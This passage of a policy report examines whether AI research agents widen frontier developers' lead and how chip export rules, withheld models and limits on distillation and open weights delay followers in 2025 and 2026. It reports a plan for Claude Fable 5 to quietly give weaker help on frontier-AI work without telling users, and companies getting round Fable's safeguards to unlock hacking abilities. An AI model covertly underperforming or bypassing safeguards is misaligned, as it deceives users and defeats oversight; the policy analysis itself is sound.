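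Cunningham and colleagues estimate that b has been about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain compounded over 16 points is about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is probably much too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling would make b only about 4%.

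The 15% threshold is just as uncertain, because it assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. If efficiency instead grows tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. Cunningham and colleagues say that b is probably rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The calculation is only a weak reason to doubt that one had begun by September 2026.

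An acceleration might also be brief. Agents are best at tasks that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, and progress on some of these tasks has a limit. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. Once a leader reaches such a limit, followers can catch up on that part of the work.

The lead can grow without any self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose a leader gains 14 points a year and a follower is 7 points, or six months, behind. If agents then double the leader's pace but raise the follower's by only half, the leader will be 14 points ahead after a year. The follower will still be six months behind, because the leader now gains 14 points in six months. Published lags could therefore hold steady while the capability gap doubles. If agents don't help the follower at all, its lag grows to nine months. Cunningham and colleagues warn that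 small differences in technical skill between developers could turn into large differences in power.

### Who gets the skill

In June 2026 Anthropic began selling Claude Fable 5 with a restriction on helping people develop frontier language models. The restriction covered work such as building pretraining systems or designing AI chips. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that recent models can "accelerate their own development" and that it did not want to speed up developers who break its terms. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the restriction to affect about 0.03% of traffic. At first the model was meant to give less effective help without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, but kept it.

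A company can therefore sell a model while withholding some of its research skill. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the South China Morning Post that Chinese developers might find it "nearly impossible" to use Fable 5 to speed up their own work. They can still use other models, including Chinese open-weight ones. The restriction also affects independent researchers. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, so the best public evidence about research agents comes from a weaker model.

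Even an unrestricted agent needs chips. The Decoder describes a future that Anthropic considers possible, in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. A small follower would need many chips to do this, because the extra workers would be copies of a model running on chips, and testing their ideas would take more chips. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If skill comes to depend on how many agents a laboratory can run, lack of compute will partly replace lack of know-how as the barrier to followers, and the companies with the most chips will benefit most.

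Unwritten skill now spreads mainly through researchers changing jobs, and agents could weaken this too. If the skill is in a private model rather than in the staff, a rival that hires them gets less of it. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues argue in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) that when AI produces a result that no person understands tacitly, others can check it but have trouble teaching or extending it. They cite a study in which experienced doctors found fewer precancerous growths without AI after using it routinely for a few months. In another, programmers who learned a new software library with AI's help understood it less well. Nobody has shown the same loss among frontier AI researchers. If it happens, it will harm the leaders too, since fewer of their people could notice when an agent's work is wrong.

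### What would favour each prediction

The clearest evidence that agents have lowered the know-how barrier would be a near-frontier model from a group that had money, chips and good agents but no experienced staff. No known group has done this. Another sign would be followers lagging the frontier by less after open-weight models become good research agents, especially on private tests and among developers whose chip supply has not changed.

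A growing gap in scores would favour the opposite prediction only if it followed the leaders' use of agents and had no better explanation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. By Anthropic's measure, Claude was leading under 1% of the company's research work in February, so agents running their own projects probably did not cause that increase. The restrictions on distillation and chips in late 2026 will make any widening in 2027 hard to interpret, because they should slow Chinese developers whether or not agents help the leaders.

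The companies could settle more of this than outsiders can. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how much of their research budget goes to running models, and to give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute to see which matters more. A simpler approach is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If extra researchers would achieve little without extra compute, a follower short of chips would gain little from downloading a good research agent.

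## Whether a temporary lead justifies nonproliferation controls

Leading AI developers usually keep a new capability to themselves for months, and it is too early to say whether AI research agents will change that. Governments can try to extend that lead with nonproliferation controls or use the time to prepare. Most people in the debate want some of both, but they disagree about whom controls delay, for how long, and what burdens they place on everyone else.

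### Keeping chips and weights from rogue actors

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make an unusually full case for controls. They propose deterring great powers and denying frontier AI capability to rogue actors, by which they mean terrorists and small pariah states.

If one great power seemed close to building AI that could overwhelm its rivals, they could spy on the project, secretly sabotage its training runs, attack the cooling or power supply of its data centres or, at worst, bomb them. Hendrycks and his co-authors think fear of these responses would restrain each side, much as fear of retaliation restrained the nuclear powers. This deterrence works only if such systems are confined to a few fairly rational governments, which is a further reason for nonproliferation.

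Proposed nonproliferation controls would cover chips, weights and access to models, to deny AI to rogue actors. Anyone selling advanced chips would need a licence naming the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Buyers with a good record could be exempt if they reported every resale. Inspectors would check that the chips were where the records listed them, using tamper-evident cameras, and the chips might also report their own location. Developers would guard their weights against theft and train their models to refuse to help with attacks.

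Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, because chips are physical objects officials can count. They also report a correlation of more than 95% between a model's training compute and its scores on standard tests. That is a good reason to track chips if the aim is to know who can train the best models. Tracking chips helps much less in keeping a fixed level of capability from terrorists, because the compute required to reach that level falls several-fold every year.

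Toner illustrates the problem by imagining that a bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by monitoring large uranium stocks and enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to monitor anyone with enough land, since soil contains traces of uranium. Rules that apply only above some amount of training compute have the same weakness. Kembery (2024) points out in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* that small models with dangerous abilities could fall below such a threshold. A regulator could keep lowering it, but would then have to supervise many more developers.

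### Using the delay to prepare

The adaptation buffer, as Toner describes it, starts when people can clearly foresee a capability and ends when it is widely available. Governments can lengthen the buffer by slowing the capability's spread or by foreseeing it sooner. Toner therefore supports modest measures to slow the spread, such as leading developers keeping new models private for a while, and wants developers to keep testing how much their models help people make weapons.

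She would use the time to train the operators of power grids and other infrastructure, build the best models' hacking skills into ordinary defensive software, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and improve disease monitoring. She says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these only as a sketch.

Toner acknowledges that this could fail if several threats arrive at once, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes already published models much better at hacking. Her argument covers only misuse by people, and she is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control. She supports chip controls meant to limit how many actors can train frontier models. She suspects that many advocates of nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own view.

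In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments could not enforce nonproliferation for long, and that trying would concentrate AI in a few companies whose failures would then affect everybody. They would rather build resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Much of the defence would be outside the models. For example, a model asked to write a polite email to a customer can't tell whether the sender is a fraudster, but the recipient's email provider can look for other signs of fraud.

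Their view depends partly on AI changing society slowly, because companies and governments take years to reorganise around a new technology. This describes banks and hospitals well, but a criminal group has fewer procedures to change. Attackers might adopt a new model in weeks while their targets take years, in which case slow adoption would be a reason for controls.

Others want governments to use the delay for national advantage. Foreign Affairs' *How AI Innovation Becomes Geopolitical Power* (2026) accepts that discoveries made with AI will reach America's rivals quickly, and urges Washington to turn them into new security capabilities before that happens. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treats resilience and risk management as core to a competitive strategy.

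### What controls cost everyone else

Defenders of open-weight models object that restrictions also keep useful technology from people who would use it harmlessly. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* gives preliminary reasons to think that good open models could help the US Defense Department choose among competing suppliers, deploy AI securely and use it for unusual jobs. Open models also let people keep their prompts private.

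Controls may also give a few companies too much power. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, warns that the government could lose the ability to protect national security interests if one AI supplier became too big to fail, but acknowledges that a decentralised market would make access to powerful AI harder to control. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that people outside Silicon Valley and a small part of Washington have little say over who gets access. RUSI adds that attention to frontier models may distract organisations from basic precautions, such as proper authentication and resistance to phishing.

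These arguments are strongest against permanent restrictions. A six-month delay keeps far less from the public than a ban does, and it gives a supplier less time to become indispensable. But governments often find temporary powers convenient to keep, and a six-month delay on each new model would leave the public permanently six months behind.

### Why controls weaken as costs fall

A control can become less effective even if nobody relaxes it. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, explains this with a model in which actors compare the value of a capability with the cost of acquiring it. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring. The number who want it increasingly exceeds the number the authorities are willing to let have it, and enforcement takes more work.

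Sytsma finds that a control regime in this model fails only if three conditions hold at once, and that policy can influence two of them. Governments can do little about falling costs, but they can change how much enforcement costs.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a capability costs $100 million, that ten hostile actors would pay that much for it, and that the number willing to pay doubles each time the cost halves. If the cost falls 6x a year, there will be 60 such actors after one year, 360 after two and 2,160 after three. A government that can afford to watch 1,000 actors will no longer be able to watch them all after about 2.6 years, and a budget ten times as large will give it only another 1.3 years. If the government can instead persuade a few cloud companies to check their own customers, so that watching a hundred times as many actors costs only ten times as much, the original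 budget will last about 5.1 years. Sytsma accordingly recommends enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises.

He also advises governments to use the time they gain to protect the inputs needed later to turn an AI capability into harm, because these may stay scarce after the models have become common. For a biological weapon, they would include DNA, laboratory equipment and experienced staff. The trial in which novices struggled to complete laboratory tasks, with or without AI, suggests that people with laboratory skills were still scarce in 2025. The advice is harder to apply to hacking, which needs fewer such inputs.

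### The arithmetic of bought time

The earlier formula for how many years an actor must wait to afford a capability gains a term if a control multiplies the cost by k. With C for today's cost, B for the actor's budget and g for the factor by which the cost falls each year, it becomes:

t = ln(k·C/B) / ln g = ln(C/B) / ln g + ln k / ln g

The second term, ln k / ln g, is the delay the control adds. It does not depend on the actor's budget, provided the actor could not already afford the capability without the control.

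| Effect of the control | Cost falls 3x a year | Cost falls 6x a year | Cost falls 16x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay from doubling the cost | 7.6 months | 4.6 months | 3 months |
| Delay from raising the cost tenfold | 25 months | 15 months | 10 months |
| Rise in cost needed for a two-year delay | 9-fold | 36-fold | 256-fold |

The three rates come from the estimates of algorithmic progress described earlier, and cheaper chips would shorten the delays further. Few licensing rules or smuggling penalties are likely to make computing 36 times as expensive. Controls of this type can therefore delay the spread of a capability by months fairly easily, but delaying it by years would be difficult.

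The formula is roughly consistent with the earlier calculation for China, in which having a sixteenth of America's compute implied a delay of about 13 months. With k at 16 and a 13-month delay, the formula implies that the cost falls about 13x a year, close to Epoch AI's best guess of 10x.

A control that raises the cost of a capability does not delay an actor that can already pay the higher price. If the cost rises from $100 million to $200 million, a state with a billion dollars to spend can still go ahead at once. Sytsma similarly concludes that such measures mainly affect actors for whom the capability is only just worth its cost.

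By contrast, a control that slows the fall in cost delays actors with smaller budgets more. In the earlier example of a $100 million capability, an actor with $5 million waits about a year longer if it is denied new methods and its costs fall 3x a year instead of 6x. The same restriction delays an actor with $50,000 by 2.7 years, because the cost must fall further to reach its budget. Keeping training methods secret could therefore cause a longer delay than a one-off rise in the price of chips, if the methods stay secret.

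### How a delay can end early

Small groups rarely train their own models, so they usually have to wait until somebody publishes one. With training costs falling 6x a year, a group with $500 would wait 5.1 years to afford a training run that now costs $5 million. In practice, it can rent a machine and run an open-weight model as soon as one is good enough, which has recently taken less than a year. Making chips more expensive for the group itself hardly matters, but a control that delays the company whose model the group will download also delays the group.

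Improvements after training can also shorten the time before other actors catch up. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe gains from letting a model work longer on a problem or from building better software around it. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Software built around a model can spread freely once people know how to build it. People using published models may therefore already be able to reach a capability that only the leaders seem to have, and criminals may discover this before testers do. Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, want developers to ask what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time.

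Controls can backfire by pushing some users from a service that the authorities can monitor to downloaded models that they cannot. Stricter identity checks or higher prices on the monitored service may have this effect. RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) models this choice and examines when changing the relative price or convenience of the two options steers users as intended, when it does little, and when it worsens uncontrolled spread. The result probably depends on how good the downloadable models are. When they are far behind, most users will put up with some inconvenience to keep the better service.

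Restrictions on distillation are less likely to push users towards unmonitored models, because they mostly affect developers who want a leader's outputs in bulk. But RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they make distillation considerably more expensive or the resulting models worse.

### Whether defenders are ready in time

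A delay helps only if defenders use it, and restrictions can hold defenders back too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models a developer that keeps a dangerous model private while others look for substitutes. Sophisticated attackers may find one by stealing the weights, distilling the model or buying access through resellers, but a hospital or a volunteer who maintains open-source software usually can't.

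With Commey's illustrative rates, sophisticated attackers find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have one, so publishing the model then would help a larger share of defenders than of sophisticated attackers. But it would also help almost every opportunist, such as a petty criminal with no other way to get the capability. A decision to publish should weigh how much harm opportunists could do and the fact that a published model can't be taken back. In Commey's larger simulation, each of the four release policies he compares comes out best under some assumptions, so the simulation is more useful for identifying what to measure than for choosing a policy.

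One of those policies gives selected defenders the model first and publishes it later. It gives them a real head start only if they finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute and before publication. If defenders finish at an average rate of μ per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and publication comes after τ years, the chance of this is:

P = μ/(μ + λ) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

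The table uses his attack rate, λ = 0.95.

| Average time defenders need | Publication after 6 months | Publication after 12 months | No publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 74% | 80% | 81% |
| 6 months | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| 12 months | 32% | 44% | 51% |

Defenders who need six months to put protections in place would gain more from halving that time than from a buffer that never ended. This supports Toner's emphasis on using the buffer well. The calculation assumes that every protection works and that no selected defender leaks the model, so defenders' real chances of success would be lower.

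Many defenders are slow to update their systems. The Wire China's *The Global AI Threat Has Arrived* (2026) notes that companies set budgets quarterly or annually, and that updating old business software can take months or years. The AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months in hacking skills. That is long enough for a browser maker to fix a flaw but not for a water company to replace its control system.

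Who gets early access also matters. Mint's *Futile to resist?* warns that defensive schemes run by the AI companies could become a club that excludes small businesses and public bodies. Early access is also useless to an organisation that has no incentive to act on it. In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Gans (2026) models a bank and an attacker that both search the bank's software for flaws. A head start gives the bank time to make repairs, and its liability for any harm determines how hard it tries. But an attacker who expects repairs will hurry, so the extra defence that stronger liability brings can cost more than the harm it prevents.

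### What the length of a lead can show

Controls can be useful even if the lead is short. A Lawfare article argues that three years of restrictions on chips and chipmaking machines opened no durable gap with China, and that the gap narrowed. But it doesn't establish how large the gap would have been without the restrictions. By the rough calculation for China, each halving of compute adds a little over three months to its lag. If controls halved China's compute, its lag would have been about three months without them, instead of six and a half. Nobody knows how much of China's compute shortage the controls caused, so the effect could be larger or smaller.

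A few months can also be valuable. In the table above, a six-month delay in publication raises the chance of being ready from 52% to 64% for defenders who need six months. The extra time matters a lot if attackers could otherwise shut down hospitals, and very little if they could only write better spam.

A long lead doesn't show that controls are needed, because a lead can last without them. Sweden's government mostly did not want nuclear weapons, and turbine blades are so hard to make that a ban on selling them would have added little to Western engine makers' lead.

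In AI, too, the time needed to gain skill can overlap with the delay from controls. Commey points out that an actor working on several requirements at once finishes when the slowest is done, whereas the times add up when one requirement must follow another. Suppose a company needs three years to learn how to train a model and one year to get the chips. If it can do both at once, a control that delays the chips by six months makes no difference. If it can only learn by experimenting on those chips, the control delays it by the full six months. Skill at training models depends heavily on experiments, so the delays should at least partly add up.

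A long lead also does not mean that a capability is dangerous. A company might stay years ahead in predicting protein shapes without giving any government a reason to restrict that capability.

### Where controls add most

Controls probably make the most difference against developers just behind the frontier. These companies seem to have nearly all the know-how they need, so a shortage of chips or of American models' outputs delays them directly. Several also publish their weights, so delaying them also delays both the people who would misuse the published models and the companies that rely on those models for customer service or programming.

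Chip controls can limit how many copies of a model a great power runs and how large a model it trains, but they cannot stop it from obtaining last year's capabilities. The limits may still be worthwhile. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends extending America's lead over China to gain time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. It also recommends technologies for resilience and policy that slows the spread of existing AI capabilities as little as possible.

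Chip controls do much less against small groups, which can rent a few chips or download a model that runs on one. Safeguards on hosted models can still deter casual misuse, and a developer's decision to withhold its weights matters a great deal. But in late 2026 the best open-weight models came from China, so American restrictions on publishing weights would not achieve much on their own. Brookings has published essays by American and Chinese experts on whether their governments could work together against misuse by non-state actors. Both governments have an interest in such cooperation, though each may suspect that the other wants to hold back its rival's companies.

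The case for delaying the spread of a capability is strongest in biology. An attack could kill many people, few legitimate users need detailed help with dangerous viruses, and governments can still control DNA orders and some equipment. But new vaccines and disease monitoring can take years to develop, so a delay of a few months would not be enough without permanent screening.

In hacking, a delay helps most with flaws that are quick to fix in widely used software, since one repair protects millions of people. A delay also does more harm here, because defenders need the same skill as attackers to find flaws, and a general restriction would take it away from many defenders. Early access for a broad group of defenders, followed by wider release, therefore suits hacking better than long-term denial.

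A new control on frontier models would do almost nothing to prevent fraud, spam and propaganda, because published models have written well enough for these uses for years and anyone can already get one.

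## Controls tried in 2025 and 2026

American officials and companies tried several kinds of control in 2025 and 2026, and China's government began to prepare some of its own. Nobody can observe when followers would have gotten a capability without a control, so the evidence on whether controls delay them is indirect, such as late releases and cancelled orders. For some measures there is no evidence.

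### Chips

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), the rule would have required licences to export the most advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for some buyers, and would have controlled exports of closed models' weights. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, formally rescinded it eighteen months later. The Bureau's notice, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), confirms that the government never enforced the rule. The rule can't have delayed anyone much, but its withdrawal may have helped some Chinese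 developers.

Since October 2023, American rules had barred exporters from sending advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that these rules left unclear whether a foreign data centre could rent its chips to a Chinese company. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, and Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips rented them there. The Diffusion Rule would have given Washington more control over those shipments. Moonshot, which trains mostly on chips rented abroad, released Kimi K2 two months after Washington withdrew the rule and the much larger K3 a year later. Moonshot might have found other suppliers, so nobody can say how much the rule would have delayed K3.

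Over the same period the government kept changing its policy on direct sales to China. In April 2025 it blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to stay within earlier limits, and in July it agreed to license them. In September it extended its trade blacklist to any company at least half owned by companies already on it. About six weeks later it suspended this extension for a year (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

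In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased sales of certain chips to China by replacing a presumption that licences would be refused with case-by-case review. A seller can ship to China at most half as many units of a chip as it ships to American customers, and the buyers must screen their own customers to stop unauthorised people from using the chips remotely. The change should have shortened Chinese developers' lag if they received many chips under it, but how many they received is unclear. The frequent reversals also make it hard to attribute a delay to any one rule, because companies could stock up while sales were legal.

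Withdrawing the Diffusion Rule also left exporters unsure whether the older licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still applied. The rule had moved that requirement to a different part of the regulations, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains. The Bureau did not clarify this until around the start of June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports the Bureau's answer that exporters had needed licences all along. Some subsidiaries may have bought chips in the meantime, but there is no public count.

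### The rule on renting chips

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 finally covered rented computing capacity. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing capacity. A data centre that already has the chips also needs a licence if it starts providing more than that amount. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

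The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). This is roughly a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. Data centres that share a workload count together, so a developer can't avoid the rule by splitting a training run between linked sites.

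Below the threshold, a Chinese developer can still rent enough unlicensed capacity in one place for experiments, or for a slow training run on the scale of a 2024 model. DeepSeek's final training run for V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on chips that score about the same as an H100. On 750 of those chips, it would have taken about five months instead of less than two. The developer cannot rent enough in one place without a license to train a flagship model on the scale of GLM-5.5, which Zhipu designed with roughly 3 trillion parameters.

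A late-November Reuters report, carried by The Business Times, described the first signs of an effect. Moonshot had reportedly dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's advanced chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Nvidia had reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four South-East Asian countries. A person familiar with Moonshot estimated that its next flagship model, Kimi K4, could slip to around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has released a major model every six months since July 2025, so K4 would otherwise be due around January, which implies a delay of about six months. This is the most specific estimate of delay for any control of the period, but it comes from one unnamed person and was made when the rule was only a week old.

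According to VOA, companies already renting out chips have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence under the new rule, so the delay to Zhipu's GLM-5.5 so far must have had mostly other causes, such as the safeguards against distillation. The rule may add to the delay in 2027.

Followers are already looking for substitutes. Moonshot has tried to rent more computing power in Europe, although the rule applies there too, and it plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, which train on a mix of Nvidia and Chinese chips. He thinks it will become clear in 2027 whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the gap with American models to widen at first, but thinks the change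 could eventually make China less vulnerable to such controls.

The rule may also not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Bureau used to advise that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user. The Bureau had also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that power. It now maintains that renting chips to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023. If suppliers fear prosecution for past deals, the rule could have more effect than its threshold suggests.

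### Models held back and a model switched off

In April 2026 Anthropic let at most a few dozen organisations use Claude Mythos Preview because it considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous for existing safeguards. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards meant to block hacking and sensitive biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the public version arrived less than three months after the restricted one.

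Restricting access to Mythos Preview kept it from distillers as well as criminals, which could have slowed other developers. There is no clear sign that it did, because in October the lag of open-weight models in hacking was still within the range testers had measured over the previous year. The restriction may still have been worthwhile, because it gave the selected organisations about two months to find and fix flaws before anyone could buy a similar model.

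Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, for all customers three days after releasing Fable 5. On 12 June, it had received a letter from the Commerce Department barring any foreign national from using either model, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it disabled the models for everyone because it could not reliably check nationality in real time. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

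The government did not publish the letter containing its order, but Bloomberg printed it a few days later. Chris McGuire, a former official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, described it on ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* as an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that a particular export needs a licence. Under the deemed export doctrine, giving a controlled item to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that the letter cited the Export Control Reform Act and rules on military and intelligence users abroad.

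It is unclear whether this authority covers a model that customers use through a website, because they receive its answers but never its weights. The Bureau had used the same reasoning to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the order as the first known American use of export controls of its kind.

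The Trump administration and Anthropic disagreed about the danger. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Amazon and five other companies had found a way round Fable's safeguards that gave access to the stronger model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any trick. Anthropic says the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, so the letter does little to settle who was right.

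On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted some "trusted partners", and on 30 June it lifted the controls, 18 days after imposing them. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Customers got Fable back on 1 July, but Anthropic still offered Mythos only to approved American institutions.

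The suspension almost certainly did not delay Chinese developers by more than a few days. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 while Fable was unavailable, and Moonshot launched K3 about two weeks after Fable returned. K3 is so large that it must have been well into training before the suspension began. Distillers lost at most 18 days of access to Fable, which had been on sale for three days before the suspension.

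The suspension showed foreign customers that Washington could cut them off overnight. At that month's G7 summit the French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that the power to do this would hurt American AI companies too. The suspension may also have pushed customers towards downloadable Chinese models, which would work against the aim of keeping advanced AI under control, but nobody has measured whether it did.

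DW reported that OpenAI also received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. By September both companies were selling a general version of their best model while restricting its most dangerous abilities. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). OpenAI reserved the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra for a small group of testers. Restricting access keeps these abilities from casual users and makes them harder to distil. No one has published a measurement of how it affects followers separately from the companies' other defences.

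### Testing that nobody outside can see

In June the Trump administration also issued Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security, and drew up a framework for reviewing new models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. The government had not published the framework by mid-October, and even which models it covered was unclear.

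The framework appears to exempt American open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks. The exemption is odd if the framework is meant to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, because nobody can recall published weights. The exemption probably made little practical difference in late 2026, since the strongest open models were Chinese. No public evidence shows that the framework delayed anyone, though its secrecy would make a delay hard to detect.

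### Bills, threats and disclosure

Congress and the administration discussed several measures against distillation and Chinese open models. On 22 April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, which would restrict foreign companies from distilling American frontier models. White (2026) writes in *Eight Days in China* that the bill would harm American researchers at least as much as Chinese laboratories, because American companies build on the Chinese models that benefit from distillation. White works for the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. The committee's vote did not restrict anyone, and the measures that cut distillation that autumn came from Anthropic and OpenAI.

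In July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the government could sanction Chinese developers that stole American technology through distillation. Companies that use open models organised against broad restrictions. Y Combinator, a start-up investor, and 178 founders and companies signed a letter that cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. Nvidia, Microsoft and Dell signed another letter. By November officials had taken no punitive action, according to a Reuters report in the Hindustan Times.

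The same report described a milder plan, in which officials hoped to discourage the use of Chinese models without a ban by making companies such as Airbnb disclose it on their websites. The House committees applied similar pressure in their November report on Chinese models, and Cursor responded by promising to explore phasing the models out. Disclosure could reduce American use of Chinese models but would do little to slow their developers. Airbnb says it runs its Chinese models only through American service providers, so losing it as a user would probably cost the developers little revenue. Enforcement could also embarrass the government, since one of its websites had used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

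### Could a ban on open weights work?

A ban would have to specify what counts as a Chinese model. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks whether it would cover an American company running such a model on its own servers, a version improved by an American start-up, or a derivative hosted in Europe. If a ban leaves out derivatives, a company could avoid it by adapting a model slightly. If it includes them, officials would have to trace the origins of a very large number of files, many of them renamed. *Where the Weight Lies* (Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers, 2026) asks whether anyone could implement such a ban.

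Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The obvious chokepoints come before publication, when a developer still needs chips and often a stronger model to learn from. Controls on American developers also face a constitutional difficulty. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections.

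Dean Ball, who advised the White House on AI and now works at OpenAI, argues that open models slow progress by discouraging investment at the frontier. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds* rejects this argument, saying it misunderstands how markets create value. If Ball is right, open release may narrow followers' lag partly by slowing the leaders. Ball has a stake in the argument because OpenAI sells closed models. The leaders' spending has risen in 2026, which so far gives his argument little support.

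An American ban would be least effective against the people it is most meant to stop, because criminals would keep their copies of K3 while law-abiding users such as hospitals deleted theirs. Users in other countries could still download new versions. Just Security similarly argues that ending the development of American open models would send the world's users to Chinese ones without slowing China.

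### Restricting closed models while open ones catch up

The United States has mostly restricted closed models, although open models with similar abilities appear within months. In May 2026, government testers at CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July they judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model about six months older. If this pattern holds, an open equivalent of Fable 5 should arrive between December 2026 and February 2027. Even a permanent ban on Fable would then keep its abilities from anyone able to run the open model for only six to eight months.

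The Diffusion Rule partly addressed this problem. It exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best open one, so its restrictions on a closed model would have lapsed once a stronger open model appeared. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on LessWrong, objects that the exemption for published weights left most open development outside the system. That is true, but an American licensing rule could not have stopped DeepSeek from publishing its weights. Officials restrict closed models partly because American companies will obey them. The policy makes sense if a delay of a few months justifies its drawbacks, but not as a way to deny anyone a capability permanently.

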